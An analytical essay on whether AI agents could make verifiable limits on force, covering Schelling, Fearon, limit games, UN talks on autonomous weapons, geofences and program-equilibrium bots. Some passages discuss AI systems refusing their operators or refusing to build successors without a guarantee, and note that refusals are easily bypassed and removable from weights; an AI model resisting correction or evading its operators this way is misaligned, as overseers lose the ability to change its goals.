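# Verifiable Self-Limitation of Force by AI Agents

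## Limited war and why limits are hard to promise

A party to a conflict limits itself when it binds itself to use less force than it could, for instance by sparing some targets or not using some weapons. The limit is verifiable if the opponent can check it and so has good reason to believe it will hold. Economists and political scientists have studied such limits between states since the 1950s. Whether AI agents could also make them, and perhaps make firmer ones, is a newer question. An AI agent here is a software system that chooses or directs uses of force, for a state or on its own behalf.

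Armed forces already use autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and AI models that sift intelligence and suggest courses of action to commanders. States still decide when to fight and when to stop. An AI agent that wages war for its own aims and has the standing to strike a bargain remains hypothetical in 2026. States have no dedicated treaty even for the systems already in service. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 dealt with what a treaty might contain, as *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) explained beforehand. They ended without firm commitments, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

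### War as a bargain

Limited war is fighting in which each side holds back means it could use. In the classic account of why enemies would do this, *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, in which what one side can get depends on what the other chooses to do. The two sides share no interests only in a war of extermination. In any other war, both would prefer to avoid some of the damage, and a side wins by gaining what it values, which may not require hurting the enemy more. Schelling compared this to a successful labor strike, which does not ruin the employer and may never even take place.

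Enemies seldom agree on limits in writing. Each may fear that offering to talk will look like eagerness to quit, and neither may trust the other to keep an agreement. Schelling argued that they can instead settle on limits tacitly, by watching each other and converging on a line that both can see and both know the other can see. He tested the idea with puzzles on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. Asked to pick heads or tails to match a partner they could not talk to, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. In war, the lines that enemies can converge on this way are differences of kind. "No gas" is such a line, and the armies in Europe kept to it in the Second World War, while "some gas" invites argument about how much, where and against whom. The puzzles only test whether people can find a limit, not whether they will keep it. A player who has matched heads with a partner has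 nothing to gain by secretly switching to tails, but a belligerent often stands to gain by breaking a limit.

The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 was Schelling's main example of limited war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966, excerpted at length in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026), he listed what each side held back. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or, apart from some fire by shore batteries, American ships at sea, and they did not bomb South Korea, not even the vital area around Pusan. Within these limits, the armies fought about as hard as those of the world wars. The US Air Force's own history, *Within Limits* (Thompson and Nalty, 1996), confirms that the United States used only conventional weapons and did not bomb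 China, even after China entered the war.

The limits were less tidy in practice. North Korean fighters strafed Suwon airfield, south of Seoul, on the fourth day of the war, so Schelling's list can only describe what came later. One American limit lasted less than a week. President Truman at first confined his aircraft to targets in South Korea. On 29 June General MacArthur, the commander in the region, approved attacks on airfields in the North. Bombers struck the one at Pyongyang before word of his decision had reached Washington, and Truman gave the same permission some hours later. Another limit was partly a fiction. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Soviet pilots flew against the Americans in Chinese uniforms. The Americans could hear them speaking Russian over the radio, and Truman kept the matter secret to avoid an outcry at home.

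Only the prospect of retaliation enforced these limits. Each side had reason to keep a limit as long as it expected the other to. Schelling added that breaking a limit is risky because the two sides may not find another in time to stop the war from spreading. Womack, in *Contra Schelling*, objects that Schelling's strategic thinking assumed two dominant powers, each in command of its own camp, and fits badly in a world of many autonomous states. That objection would apply at least as much to a world of many AI agents, and it also applies to the two-player models below.

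### Fearon's puzzle

If enemies can bargain over how they fight, they could presumably bargain to avoid fighting altogether. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to accept the eventual settlement beforehand.

His model is short. States A and B dispute something divisible, such as territory, whose whole value is 1. Let x be A's share in a peaceful split, p the probability that A would win a war and take everything, and cA and cB what the war would cost each side, in the same units. War is then worth p − cA to A, on average, and 1 − p − cB to B. A does at least as well from the split as from war if x ≥ p − cA. B, whose share is 1 − x, does at least as well if 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x ≤ p + cB. So both sides prefer peace to war for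 any x in the bargaining range

p − cA ≤ x ≤ p + cB

except that at the very ends one side is indifferent. The range is cA + cB wide, which means that it exists whenever war costs anything at all. Fearon's illustration has two players who can share $100 or pay $20 apiece to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

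This theorem assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the thing in dispute can be finely divided. Fearon considered disputes where it cannot be, such as who sits on a throne, and found indivisibility a weak explanation of war, since states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to another one. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell went further. He argued that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements both sides prefer to fighting, and the trouble is that neither can bind itself to keep them.

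Fearon concluded that rational states fail to settle within the bargaining range for two main reasons. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate them. If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side's chances were about even. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

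The other reason is the inability to commit. Fearon pictures two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to kill the other by stealth but would rather have peace than a gunfight. Neither can trust the other to keep the peace, because there is no sheriff to punish a shot in the back. States are in the same position when striking first gives a large enough advantage. Let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and ps its chance if it strikes second. A has no reason to attack only if its share x ≥ pf − cA, and B has none only if x ≤ ps + cB. No x meets both conditions once pf − ps exceeds cA + cB. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever strikes first wins three times in four. A first strike is then worth $55 to either side after the cost of fighting, and $100 cannot give both of them $55. Fearon doubted that leaders often face first-strike advantages this large, even in July 1914.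 He thought that first-strike advantages do most of their harm by narrowing the range of settlements both sides prefer to war.

Powell's article gives reasons to treat commitment as the more persistent problem. After a few years of civil war, the fighters on both sides usually know each other's strength well, yet they keep fighting. Britain's growing certainty about Hitler's aims in 1939 brought war closer. Powell traces the main commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power, because a side that expects to become much stronger cannot easily make a credible promise to show restraint later.

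Fearon and Powell ask why states go to war, but much of their reasoning also applies to how states fight. By keeping a limit, both sides could avoid damage that does not change the result, though the same two obstacles stand in the way. The analogy is imperfect because a limit can change who wins. A side that was counting on a particular weapon has a genuine reason to refuse a limit that rules it out.

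### The limit game

A small game shows the commitment half of the problem on its own. A mathematical game consists of players, each player's choices, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. In the limit game, two agents, A and B, decide simultaneously whether to keep or break a limit on force. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
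|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Both agents keeping the limit is not an equilibrium, since either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking it. Both breaking it is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches to keeping it drops from 1 to 0. Yet moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because an agent that is certain its opponent will keep the limit gains the most by breaking it.

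If the lone breaker's payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, a surprise breach still has a positive payoff, but a smaller one than a war in which both sides hold back.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaks it** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is now an equilibrium for both sides to keep the limit, because a side that broke it alone would get 2 instead of 3, but it is still an equilibrium for both to break it. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to keep the limit. If that probability is q, keeping the limit gives A 3q on average and breaking it gives 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so keeping it is better whenever q is above one half. In the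 first version, breaking gives 1 + 4q, which is more than 3q for every q.

In the stag hunt, assurance is enough. If A can show that it will keep the limit, B's best reply is to keep it too, and A needs no promise in return. In the first version, if A alone commits to the limit, B breaks it and collects 5 while A gets 0. There the limit holds only if binding commitments cover both agents, and neither should commit unless the other does too. One proposed way to arrange this is to use programs that read each other before they act.

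Talking does not seem enough to solve this stag hunt, although Fearon thought two states would have little trouble with one because they can talk. An agent that planned to break the limit would still want its opponent to keep it, because its payoff would then be 2 rather than 1, so it would make the same reassuring announcement as an honest agent. Evidence about what the agent will actually do is therefore more useful than the announcement.

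Which version a conflict resembles depends largely on how much a side gains from surprise. If one breach can disarm the victim, the payoff looks like 5. If the victim can survive the breach and retaliate, the payoff looks more like 2. This is probably part of why the Korean limits lasted, since a raid across the Yalu would have invited retaliation the following week. Reciprocity stops working in the case of Fearon's gunslingers, because a victim that does not survive the first breach cannot retaliate, however long the two sides had expected to go on dealing with each other.

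### Why software might promise more firmly

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that a bargainer can sometimes limit an opponent's choices only by first limiting their own. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 could make an irrevocable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller then faces someone who really will not pay more than that. A negotiator can also send an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see that this is so.

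Schelling had human envoys in mind. Extending his argument to software is an inference, and for weapons it is so far only a proposal, but the analogy is close. An opponent can read a program's instructions, unlike a cabinet's intentions. It can also run a copy through thousands of staged provocations to see how the program responds. The side that owns the program can lock it before the fighting starts and load the same version into every weapon, so that no commander loosens the limit ahead of orders, as MacArthur did.

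How much an opponent learns from reading an agent's program depends on the program. A short hand-written rule against crossing a river is easy to check. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably, so an opponent who has all of them may still not know what the network will do under attack.

The house buyer's trick can also be undone, because the seller can look for the person who holds the bet and offer a modest sum to cancel it. Similarly, a military that can install a program can usually replace it, so its promise is only as firm as the obstacles to replacing the program.

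## What counts as a verifiable limit on force

Suppose state A announces that its armed drones will not strike north of a certain river. This limit divides everything the drones could do into permitted and forbidden actions. The condition that separates them, here "the target is south of the river", is the limit's predicate, a term from logic for a statement that is true or false of each case. To limit anything, the predicate must rule out some use of force that A could carry out and might one day want to.

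The limit is verifiable if A's opponent, B, can get evidence for it that does not rest on A's word and that A would probably fail to produce if the limit were a sham. Suppose B thinks the limit has a 20 percent chance of being real, and expects unlimited drones to cross the river. As in the stag hunt, A's announcement alone should not change B's mind. B's engineers then run a test that limited drones always pass and unlimited drones pass one time in ten. In 100 such cases, all 20 limited fleets would pass and so would 8 of the 80 unlimited ones, so a pass raises the chance that the limit is real to 20 in 28, or about 71 percent. That is above one half, the point at which B does best in the stag hunt to keep its own limit too.

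### Promises, signals, reputations and orders

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. One option is a costly signal, an expensive action meant to show intentions. This helps less than one might expect, because an aggressive state would willingly take the same action if that kept its rivals quiet until its lead was secure, and it would still have all its weapons afterwards.

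A reputation is better evidence than a promise because it consists of things the agent has done. But the agent can still act differently tomorrow, and a reputation restrains only an agent that expects to need it later. With software, the record is also mainly evidence about the program that produced it. If A installs a new model in its drones, five years of good conduct by the old one are weak evidence about what the new one will do.

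A commander's order binds the people and machines below the commander, who can withdraw it at any time. Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, work similarly. Patell and Guest note that they stop an individual from firing a weapon without authorization, while the military as a whole can still fire it. These locks suggest that a state can lock a weapon reliably if it wants to, but to serve as a limit between enemies, a lock would also have to hold against the state's own leaders.

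An agent with no missiles would reassure B completely, but it is limiting itself only if it gave up missiles that it had or could have built. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use the word disarmament for a commitment not to take certain actions. In their models, the player loses those actions, so they no longer appear in the payoff table. If both agents in the limit game lose the option of breaking the limit, the only outcome left is (3, 3). Real disarmament is less final, since a state that has scrapped its missiles still knows how to build them.

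### Four tests

B can rely on the river limit only if the limit binds A and covers all the force that matters, B can check it, and the two sides agree on what would breach it.

Limits can bind to different degrees. A limit binds an agent if the agent cannot get around it, or would lose more than it would gain by doing so. In the first version of the limit game, a forfeit of more than 2 would be enough to deter a player from breaking the limit alone. Delay can also make a limit bind. If A needs three weeks to reprogram its drone fleet and B would notice within one week, A cannot use the reprogrammed drones to surprise B.

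The check has to cover the actual weapons A will use, and A has to be willing to allow it. A military that lets an enemy examine its drones closely enough to trust them may also show the enemy how to shoot them down. Patell and Guest see the same problem with advanced AI, since a state that opened its systems to inspection might teach its rivals how to build them.

Even perfect limits on A's drones would do little to reassure B if A also has artillery that reaches across the river. Coverage is usually harder to establish than anything about a single weapon. In Patell and Guest's case, rivals would have to be confident that the AI systems they know about are harmless and that there are no others. Inspecting one data center does not rule out a second, so Patell and Guest think inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across the country.

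Even when the limit is a river, the two sides can disagree about whether it was breached. In November 1950, MacArthur had permission to bomb the Korean end of the Yalu bridges but not the Chinese end, a limit that was hard to follow from a bomber. Similarly, a jammed drone might drift over a river and crash. Unless the two sides have agreed beforehand whether that counts as a breach, the side that crossed can pass off a real breach as an accident, and the other side can treat an accident as a reason to retaliate.

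### Weapons that cannot and weapons that will not

A could keep its drones south of the river by giving them batteries too small to go further or by writing software that turns them back. The batteries limit the drones' capability, while the software limits their propensity, AI researchers' term for how a system tends to behave given what it can do. Software that restricts where a weapon can operate is called a geofence. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, with a geofence that disables it when it enters an adversary's airspace, even though its target is within range. Anyone who can rewrite the software can restore the missile's full range, but extending the range of a drone with a small battery requires rebuilding the drone.

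Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action a state takes now that will make some use of force very difficult or impossible for it later. They suggest two forms for AI systems, which could either lack dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design a devastating new weapon, or have them and refuse to use them, even when their operators ask. Such a guarantee would completely reassure rivals who believed it, but Patell and Guest consider it speculative and give several reasons why it would be hard to achieve.

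Dangerous abilities may arise as a by-product of general ability, so a developer would have to remove them deliberately. Even then, a system that only did ordinary research might invent something its owner could turn into a weapon, and forbidding that research would mean giving up its benefits. Developers also cannot yet make AI systems refuse dangerous requests reliably, and users often find ways round the refusals. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse.

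A system that keeps a limit might still help build a successor that does not. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on a successor unless it carries the same guarantee. They are wary of this because it would make the goals of AI systems deliberately hard to change. Safety researchers generally want to be able to change those goals in case they turn out to be wrong, and the same technique could fix bad principles in place as easily as good ones.

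Who sets the limit also matters, because whoever sets it can often lift it. A developer can write a limit into a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it, but can also revise the document a month later. A state can likewise set limits by law or doctrine and then change them. If an agent adopted a limit on its own, it would also be unclear whether its owners could overrule it, but agents with that much independence are still hypothetical.

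The UN talks on autonomous weapons deal with limits that states set. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. One version of the expert group's provisional text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), places the obligations of humanitarian law on states and people rather than on machines. Under it, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. That would help keep the weapon under its owner's control, but an opponent would want more, because the owner could also change the parameters.

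### Checking before and after

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment ex post verifiable if the other players or an outside observer can tell by watching the game whether a player has kept it. The river limit qualifies, since B can see where the bombs fall, but a pledge that the drones are not planning a surprise attack does not, because there is nothing to see until the attack comes. Verifying a pledge about how a player makes decisions requires seeing the decision-making itself, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld doubt anyone can do when the decisions happen in people's heads.

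Checking afterwards therefore works for human governments as well as for software, and B does not need to read any code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that nearly every kind of outside enforcement depends on such checks, since a court cannot penalize a breach that nobody can detect.

In war, watching for breaches can detect one too late. Fearon's gunslinger learns that the other has broken the peace only when he is shot. Watching also tests a limit only in the situations that happen to arise, so ten quiet years on the river are little evidence of what A would do if it could suddenly win the war with one strike. It may also be hard to tell who committed a breach, or the victim may prefer to hide it, as Truman did with the Soviet pilots in Korea.

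Checks made in advance, such as reading the program or staging attacks on a copy of it, can catch a faulty limit before it does harm, but they require access that militaries rarely give their enemies. It seems reasonable to insist on advance checks where a single breach would not be survivable, and otherwise to rely on checks afterwards.

### How hard the predicate is for a machine

Each kind of limit requires the weapon to determine some fact before it acts, and some of these facts are much harder to determine than others.

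| Limit on | Question the weapon must settle | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | How long has the weapon been active? | A clock, or a battery that runs down |
| Number of strikes | How many times has it fired? | A counter |
| Area | Where is the weapon? | A position and a map |
| Targets that are military by nature | Is that object a tank? | Sensors and a way to classify what they pick up |
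| Targets that are military by use | Is that bus carrying soldiers at the moment? | Fresh intelligence about the object |
| First strikes | Who attacked whom? | A history of events and a rule for what counts as an attack |

Clocks and counters only have to measure the weapon itself. A geofence needs outside information, typically a satellite signal, but Patell and Guest think it would still be fairly hard to fool and fairly easy to agree on, because the mechanism is simple.

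Judging targets is harder, and some are harder to judge than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compares them. A tank or a warship is a military object by its nature and will almost certainly still be one when the weapon arrives. A civilian bus is a military target only while it carries troops, so if they get off after the weapon is programmed but before it strikes, the weapon hits a civilian bus.

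"No first strike" is the hardest predicate in the table, and better sensors would solve only part of the problem. To apply it, a machine needs a definition of an attack, which might or might not include a blockade, a computer intrusion that blinds a radar, or a missile still on its launcher. It also needs a starting point for the conflict, which can be disputed. North Korea, for example, has always maintained that the South attacked first in June 1950. Claims to be defending another country add a further difficulty. Patell and Guest point out that the United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran this way, and that a state with powerful AI could use the same reasoning for a much larger attack. People argue over such questions for decades, so A and B may have no agreed answer against which to test the machine.

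The limits that are easy to verify leave out most of what people care about in war. A drone that stays inside a ten-kilometer square and shuts down after a day can still kill everyone in the square.

### Mines that expire

Some mines already have a built-in limit. The technical annex to the CCW's 1996 Amended Protocol II sets rules for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for instance by using up its battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

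The battery is a firmer limit than software could be, because no order can recharge a mine already in a field. The annex consists of dates and percentages, so the two sides would also have little to argue about. But the protocol gives B no right to test the mines, and B would have to test about 3,000 and find no failures to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 outlasts the limit.

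Coverage is even less complete. An army may use anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms if it lays them by hand in a field that it marks, fences and monitors. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires the mechanisms only to the extent feasible. When one minefield expires, the army can scatter another. The limit serves its purpose of making mines less dangerous to people who walk there months later, but it does little to restrict how an army fights in the meantime.

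### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed weapons that pick their own targets under the same convention for more than ten years. Its expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 text repeated these limits and added one on the number of engagements. It also proposed a defined perimeter and called for weapons that their owners can switch off in good time, or that destroy or deactivate themselves.

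A machine can evaluate these conditions, apart from the choice of targets. The text does much less to let states check each other's compliance. Each state would review its own weapons, and the text only encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily, taking national security and commercial secrets into account. If A's drones ignored their perimeter, B would find out only when they arrived.

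The group's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this wording leaves the boundary of the weapon unclear. Earlier drafts referred to components that were functionally integrated, as a launcher and its missile are. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a third system fire, and these roles may change with each strike. Sari thinks the new wording may make it impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. That would make it hard to assess what is covered and easy to dispute breaches.

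Other parts of the text had become weaker. The draft for the final session no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked for the restriction back. A week after the report's adoption, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. At the same meeting, Russia argued that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey had joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

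The review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the report, and all 128 parties had to agree. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of drafting, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The conference left open whether the eventual instrument will be legally binding. As of December 2026, the limits on area, duration and targets remain proposals, and any one state can prevent the convention from adopting them.

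### Governors and shields

Engineers have also proposed building limits into the weapon's own decisions. In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues described an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of a weapon that proposes a strike and the part that carries it out. It blocks the strike if a prohibition drawn from the laws of war applies, or if nothing in the weapon's rules of engagement calls for it. They built a prototype and tested it in simulation. Patell and Guest mention later work that considered using such a governor to keep autonomous weapons within the law and found several unsolved technical problems. They consider the greatest to be turning a legal or moral constraint into signals a machine can act on.

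The governor's rules are explicit, so an opponent who obtained them could read them. Its decisions would still depend on whether the weapon correctly identified what its sensors detected. More importantly, Arkin designed the governor to hold a weapon to the law and to its own side's rules of engagement, which that side can rewrite whenever it likes. To serve as a limit between enemies, the governor would need some protection against changes by its owner.

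Active shields address that problem more directly. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed them in the 1980s. As Patell and Guest recount, he argued that defense had always required weapons that were also useful for attack, and that better technology might separate the two. A weapon that can sense its surroundings could have a built-in constraint that lets it fire only in response to aggression. If the constraint held, the owner could not use the weapon for a first strike, which would make it a foreclosure guarantee. Nobody has built such a shield.

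Rivals would have to be sure that the weapon was a shield, that its owner could not remove the constraint, and that the owner was not building replacements without the constraint. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal. This condition may be more demanding than it sounds, because a shield that shoots down missiles protects a state from retaliation after it has attacked with other weapons. Its rivals might reasonably feel less safe once it had such a shield, even if the shield could never fire first.

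A shield would also have to be hard to fool, whether by enemies who want it to stay locked or by an owner who wants it to open. Each side has a reason to push for firing conditions it secretly knows how to fake, so they may struggle to agree on what counts as an attack.

An imperfect shield could still be worth having, because it would change an opponent's calculations if it usually worked in defense and usually failed in a first strike. But it would not limit the fighting once an attack had unlocked it. Two states that both relied on shields would still need another limit, perhaps on area or targets, to keep a war between them small.

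## Limits that depend on reading the other agent's code

In the first version of the limit game, neither agent should bind itself unless the other does too. A program game lets each agent make its commitment conditional on the other's. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then keeps or breaks the limit, and the players receive the payoffs from the table. The standard solution concept for these games comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only its own program.

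The results that follow are mostly theorems and simulations about programs a few lines long. No known weapon runs one.

### Matching code

The simplest program that bases its limit on the other agent's code keeps the limit if that code is identical to its own and breaks it otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this program to papers from the 1980s by R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

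Suppose both agents in the limit game submit CliqueBot. The codes match, so both keep the limit and get 3. If A submits any other program, B's program detects the difference and breaks the limit, so A gets at most 1 and can no longer collect 5 by breaking the limit while B keeps it. Neither agent therefore gains by switching. The old outcome, in which both break the limit, also remains stable. If both agents submit programs that always break it, neither can get more than 1 by changing its own program.

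CliqueBot is brittle because two versions that differ by one space will fight each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Two militaries using this approach would have to agree on every character of the code. They could agree on a short shared module and compare only that, but then the code outside the module might change what the weapon does.

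### Looking for a proof

A sturdier program would look at what the opponent does rather than how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues study one called FairBot, which keeps the limit if there is a proof that the opponent will keep it against FairBot, and otherwise breaks it. "Proof" here means a formal derivation from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Logicians can encode any program as a number, so a statement about what a program does becomes a statement about numbers.

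FairBot keeps the limit against a program that always keeps it, because the proof that the program will do so is short. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot breaks the limit against a program that always breaks it, because there is no proof that the program will keep it. Under the same assumption, no opponent can break the limit while FairBot keeps it.

Two FairBots look like a harder case, because each keeps the limit only if it can prove that the other will. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) described a bounded version of this match to audiences totaling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95 percent guessed that neither program would find a proof and that both would defect, which here means breaking the limit.

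In fact both keep it, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement P. If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then they prove P itself. For most statements the axioms cannot prove the first part, since that would mean vouching for their own reliability. A statement about two FairBots is special, because the programs act on proofs and so make the statement true. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two FairBots, A and B, with different code:

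1. If there is a proof that B keeps the limit, A finds it and keeps the limit. If there is a proof that A keeps the limit, B does the same. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so the axioms can prove them.
2. Let P be "A and B both keep the limit". A proof of P yields a proof about A and a proof about B.
3. So if P is provable, both programs keep the limit, and P is true. The axioms can prove this as well.
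4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both keep the limit.

Critch and colleagues cite the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that depends on the patient believing it will work. By Löb's theorem, the cure will work. Mutual restraint and mutual breaking both seem possible for two FairBots, but they end up at restraint because each searches for a proof that the other will restrain itself.

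No computer can run FairBot as defined, because it would have to search infinitely many proofs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches only proofs up to a set length and breaks the limit unless it finds one showing that the other agent will keep it. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two copies of DupocBot keep the limit once the search length is large enough. How large it must be is still an open question, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians to find an explicit threshold.

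Searching for a proof by going through every possible text in alphabetical order would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues note that the programs finish in a fraction of a second if they try the right proof first. Two militaries could presumably hand over the proof along with the code, so that each program would only have to check it.

DupocBot rewards an opponent's restraint only if the opponent's code is simple enough to analyze. Barasz and colleagues think FairBot wastes an opportunity when it keeps the limit against a program that would keep it no matter what. Their PrudentBot therefore also requires a proof that the opponent would break the limit against a program that always breaks it. PrudentBot keeps the limit with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it breaks the limit against a program that always keeps it and receives a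 payoff of 5. An agent that disarms unconditionally could expect any opponent built like PrudentBot to break the limit against it.

### Running the other program

A program can also run the opponent's code and copy what it does, instead of proving things about it. If both programs do this, each runs the other forever. Oesterheld's solution, the ε-grounded FairBot, keeps the limit with a small probability ε without running the opponent's code. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against FairBot and copies the opponent's choice.

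When two ε-grounded programs meet, each nested run has the same chance ε of stopping with "keep". Eventually one does, and the answer passes back up the chain, so both keep the limit. If ε is 5 percent, the chain is 20 runs long on average. Against a program that always breaks the limit, the ε-grounded program still keeps it one time in twenty. The breaker then averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with the 3 it would get from restraint. With the limit game's payoffs, mutual restraint remains an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one third. If a single breach could be fatal, though, even one chance in twenty is a high risk.

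Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulating the other agent's program works even on programs that nobody can prove much about, such as large neural networks. The method has trouble with more than two players, because if each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, the number of simulations can grow without end. They fix this by having each program control the random numbers that its simulated opponents receive, so that each simulation goes less deep than the one that started it and the process ends. A group of armed agents could do this with separate random numbers, but sharing one random sequence would let them sustain a wider range of outcomes.

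Programs built on these different principles can detect each other's restraint. Oesterheld proved that the ε-grounded FairBot, DupocBot, a variant that checks whether its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and a slightly adapted PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

### A program for graded force

Limits in war are usually a matter of degree, but these programs choose between two actions. DupocBot's rule extends to levels of force, for example from 0 (none) to 10 (everything an agent has). The program below stays at level k if it can prove that its opponent will stay at or below k, and otherwise uses a higher level m. It considers only proofs of length n or less.

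```
program GRADED(k, m, n):
    claim = "the opponent uses level k or lower against this program"
    if some proof of the claim has at most n symbols:
        use level k
    else:
        use level m
```

When GRADED meets a copy of itself with k = 3 and m = 8, it uses level 3 if there is a short enough proof that the copy stays at or below 3. The copy is identical, so it does the same. A short enough proof of the claim therefore implies that the claim is true, which is the condition for the bounded form of Löb's theorem. So for large enough n, the proof exists and both programs use level 3.

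Against a program that always uses level 8, the claim is false and has no proof, so GRADED finishes its search without finding one and also uses level 8. The other program therefore gains nothing from GRADED's conditional restraint.

Suppose the opponent follows the same rule with the same levels, but a different team wrote its code in a different programming language. The four-step argument for two FairBots still applies because it does not depend on matching code. If both programs search far enough, both use level 3. If the opponent is instead a neural network that would have stayed at level 3, there may be no short proof that it would. Without one, GRADED uses level 8 even though the opponent would have held back.

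A small disagreement about the limit is just as bad. Suppose one side submits GRADED with k = 3 and the other submits it with k = 2. The second program uses level 2 only if it can prove that the first will use level 2 or lower. The first only ever uses 3 or 8, so no such proof exists and the second uses level 8. The first therefore cannot prove that the second will stay at level 3 or lower, and it also uses level 8. The result is a large war, although both sides wrote programs for a limited one. They could avoid this by setting the level a program uses separately from the highest level it accepts from its opponent. A program that uses level 2 and accepts up to level 3 would cooperate with the first program.

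A program that tries for the lowest limit and then falls back to the next one up would be better still. Critch and colleagues pose almost this problem. They add a third action, "encroach", that is more tempting and more harmful than ordinary defection. Both players get 2 if they both cooperate, 1 if they both defect and 0 if they both encroach. They ask for a program that aims for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection if that fails, and encroaches only as a last resort. This is difficult because the second search has to take account of the first one's failure.

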